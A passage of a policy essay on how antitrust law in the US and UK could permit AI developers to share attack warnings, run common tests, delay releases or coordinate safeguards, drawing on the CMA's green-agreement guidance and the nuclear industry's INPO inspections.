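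Anthropic's essay on a coordinated pause called for terms that specify who decides disputes. Felstead considers a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement among developers. If only an independent body can start and end a delay, the company with the weakest model cannot prolong it, and the group cannot declare a rival's model dangerous without evidence. However, the body needs time to run tests, and involving it means more people learn the secret.

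Developers could most easily get around this condition by choosing a friendly auditor. An auditor that gets 90% of its income from five developers has a strong reason to please them. A government agency could choose the auditor instead and charge the developers a fixed fee.

### Members and information

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, wants American agencies to presume that some data sharing is lawful, whatever the companies' market share. ICLE proposes four conditions:

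- An independent third party runs the arrangement.
- The companies share only aggregated or anonymous data.
- They leave out current prices, output and business plans.
- Other companies can join on non-discriminatory terms.

*Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute* (2026) quotes a similar list from Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel. In Abbott's view, an agreement should lose its protection if it excludes others without a technical or investment-based reason, if the companies exchange sensitive information that the project does not need, or if it contains a naked limit on output. The last condition would rule out most coordinated pauses.

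Open membership and a right of appeal prevent a group from shutting out rivals. Exclusion can harm rivals even when a project is beneficial. In April 2026, Anthropic gave companies including Google and Microsoft early access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their own software. ProMarket objected that Google could use the model to secure its browser while smaller competitors could not, and that a court might see the project as a joint refusal to deal. The legal argument is weak if Anthropic chose the companies alone, but the smaller competitors are at a disadvantage either way.

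Every extra member makes a leak more likely, and a company that wants to distil other developers' models might apply to join. Appeals also take time. A group could evade the open-membership condition by charging a high fee, or by admitting everyone and moving the useful conversations to a private chat.

The ban on exchanging prices and product plans makes it harder for developers to delay products or raise prices together. The British rule is slightly looser. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA publishes its sustainability guidance*, companies may share information that is objectively necessary and proportionate to the agreement's aims.

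American agencies once had much stricter conditions for sharing health-care data. A third party had to collect the data from at least five contributors, none supplying more than 25%, and publish only totals that were more than three months old. The agencies withdrew these conditions in 2023, as ICLE notes.

Three AI developers could never meet these conditions, and a warning about an attack may be useless after three months. ICLE would therefore let companies share technical details of cyberattacks immediately, as long as they left out commercial information. CEI wants a much broader safe harbour that also covers problems such as hallucinations, which are false answers that a chatbot gives confidently. This seems too broad, because accuracy is one of the things customers pay for and developers compete on.

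A company can reveal its plans without discussing them. Felstead warns that a competitor with access to an unreleased model may be able to infer sensitive information from it. If a developer asks its rivals to finish testing a model by 1 March, they can guess that it will come out soon afterwards. An outside evaluator could run the tests without telling the rivals.

### Records of meetings

The Defense Production Act already requires a full transcript of the meetings where companies and officials develop an agreement. Records help investigators detect all three harms, but they reduce secrecy somewhat and may make engineers less frank. Companies can also settle everything by phone beforehand, so that the transcript of the official meeting reveals little.

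The government can also be too secretive. In August 2026, the Trump administration told a few technology companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern that companies left out of the briefing might not know enough to take part. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

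### Felstead, Hanley and Rao, and the British guidance

Felstead wants Congress to exempt good-faith information sharing and to bring pauses under the joint research statute. He also wants the agencies to write new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research. He offers these proposals as starting points and opposes a general exemption for AI developers.

His proposal for pauses has a gap, because the joint research statute guarantees only the rule of reason, under which courts may still refuse to count benefits to public safety, as in the engineers' case. Developers could therefore agree to an honest, short pause and still lose in court. Congress would also have to tell courts to weigh safety.

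The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 included a safe harbour for joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead concedes that this would probably not help frontier developers, since there are so few of them. It is still useful to ask whether comparable independent work would continue outside a joint safety project. If all the leading developers moved their work on detecting sabotage into one team, there might be no other team whose progress could show that the joint team was slow.

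Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, reject the exemption that Felstead wants for some safety work. They call the industry's request for one a ruse, and propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has "real leadership". The advantage is that developers could start talking without waiting for Congress, and customers and states would keep the right to sue. But no structure for the talks can make a joint delay safe under existing law, so talks without an exemption are much better suited to sharing attack warnings and test methods than to agreeing on pauses.

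The CMA has given companies the fullest guidance on what they may do. Its list of agreements that are unlikely to cause problems includes those to set non-binding industry targets and those to jointly develop products that none of the companies could develop alone. The developers in the water-plant example might not qualify under the second category, since each could eventually build a fix alone.

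Companies that are still unsure can ask the CMA for informal advice. If they withhold nothing relevant, the CMA will not fine them even if it later has doubts about the agreement, according to Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements*. This is more protection than an American business review letter offers.

The CMA also applies a more generous test to climate agreements. Normally, the customers who buy a product must gain more from an agreement than they lose. For agreements that help fight climate change, the CMA may count benefits to all British consumers.

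AI safety agreements would need the same treatment. Suppose a delay costs five million British subscribers £2 each, or £10 million in total, and the protection it gives from attacks is worth 20p to every person in the country. The normal test counts only the subscribers' share of that benefit, which is £1 million, so the delay fails. Counting all 69 million people raises the benefit to £13.8 million, which is enough for the delay to pass. But the guidance covers only environmental agreements, so AI developers cannot count the wider benefit in this way unless the CMA extends it.

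### Inspections by other nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry has organized joint safety work since 1979. In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had properly warned the operators in Pennsylvania. That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, share reports of faults and inspect plants. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

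A team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other operators visits each plant about every two years. They watch people work, interview them and check how the company maintains its equipment. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and privately tells chief executives the grades. A poor grade is embarrassing and can raise the plant's insurance premiums.

INPO can put real pressure on a company. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO strongly criticized the owner's senior managers, and the company's top two executives left in 1988.

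American reactors have become much safer since 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s, and the country has had no other accident as serious as Three Mile Island. But the Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience, so these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from INPO. INPO's inspectors also miss problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, after years of inspections by both INPO and the Commission.

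Nuclear operators and AI developers both have reason to worry about each other's accidents, because a disaster at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them. But most electric utilities were local monopolies in 1979, so an Ohio utility could share everything it knew with one in Pennsylvania without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn training methods worth billions of dollars, so an AI institute would have to use its own permanent inspectors, much like the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed.

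It would also have less official backing. The Commission can shut down a reactor whatever INPO thinks, while the government's reviews of frontier models are voluntary. INPO also inspects each plant separately and doesn't ask healthy plants to shut down when another fails. Its record supports sharing incidents and inspecting developers, but offers little support for a coordinated pause.

### Five agreements

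The table applies the conditions to five agreements. The last column shows what the law should allow, which in some cases is more than American law allows now.

| Agreement | What the terms would need | Should the law allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a newly found attack | Technical details only, warnings for affected outsiders, and a free choice of response | Yes, without prior approval |
| A common test method | Freedom to run other tests and publish scores, with outsiders able to join and appeal | Yes |
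| A 60-day release delay | A specific flaw, a fixed end date, an independent body that can end it early, and official records | Only with prompt government approval |
| A common start date for a safeguard | Freedom to start earlier | Yes as a deadline; almost never as an earliest date |
| Refusing computing power to developers who fail an audit | No terms are enough, since a startup could fail before it won an appeal | No; leave the penalty to the government |

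Whether to allow the release delay is one of the two hardest decisions. In the water-plant example, A, B and C share a fix and agree to wait up to 60 days before releasing their models. The best reason for a joint delay is that if A released its model early, attackers could use it, and the public would gain little from B and C waiting. The strongest objection is that each company might have waited anyway, in which case the promise adds only legal risk and a chance to collude.

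An evaluator should first confirm that all three models have the flaw. Any developer with a working fix should be free to release its model, including D, which never joined the agreement. Approval under the Defense Production Act takes months, so it would come too late for a 60-day delay. Congress could instead let the delay begin when the companies notify an official, and require it to end after 14 days unless the official approves the remaining days. The official would have to explain why it was not enough for the companies to share the fix and choose their own release dates.

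Whether to allow an agreement on a common start date is a close question only when starting early would create a danger. Suppose five developers have a new filter that blocks a way of getting weapons advice from their models. Once the first developer turns it on, attackers may work out what it blocks and use the same method on the other four. A common date five days away would give everyone time to install the filter, but it would also leave the fastest developer's model exposed for those five days.

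The law could allow developers to agree to delay a filter for a few days if an independent body agreed that starting early would reveal the trick the filter blocks. Any developer that saw the trick used against its own model should still be able to turn on the filter immediately. Saving money or computing power should never count as a reason for delay. A start date two years away, like the one in the earlier sabotage-detection example, would not qualify even if the developers could show a real danger in starting early.

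### Keeping dangers secret without hiding collusion

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, but secrecy also helps sustain collusion. Five developers could say that they must delay a new safeguard because explaining it would help terrorists, and outsiders would have no way to check whether that was true.

The software industry has dealt with a milder version of this problem. In June 2017, Google researchers warned chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most of the world's computers. The companies planned to reveal them together on 9 January 2018, but the news leaked a few days early. Apple had already shipped some protection in December, which it could do because the companies were keeping the details secret but not holding back every fix. However, many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws only when the public did, and Intel had not told the US government's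 computer emergency team.

AI developers could keep a dangerous method secret but still publish that their agreement exists, who has joined it, what kind of limit it sets and when it ends. They might announce, for example, that three companies are delaying models until 1 May because of a threat to infrastructure. If even that announcement would help attackers, an official could postpone it for 30 days. The full record, except for the dangerous details, could become public after a year.

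INPO shows that more secrecy can sometimes work. Its inspection reports are confidential, partly so that operators will be frank. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold INPO reports from a campaign group. But the Commission could read those reports and had its own inspectors at the plants. A secret agreement among AI developers would need a similar check by people who understood the technology and did not work for the companies.

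Notifying one official is not enough, because an administration might be friendly to the companies. The FTC and a group of state attorneys general could receive the same notice under strict confidentiality rules, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Any member of the agreement should also be free to tell them that a delay is unnecessary. A reward for reporting a secret AI agreement, like Daimler's immunity in the AdBlue case, could make such an agreement harder to sustain.

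A group of companies could still exaggerate a real danger to justify a delay. If the only people who understand a new attack work for those companies, an official may have to accept their word for the first few days. After that, an independent evaluator should try to reproduce the attack, and the delay should end if the evaluator cannot.
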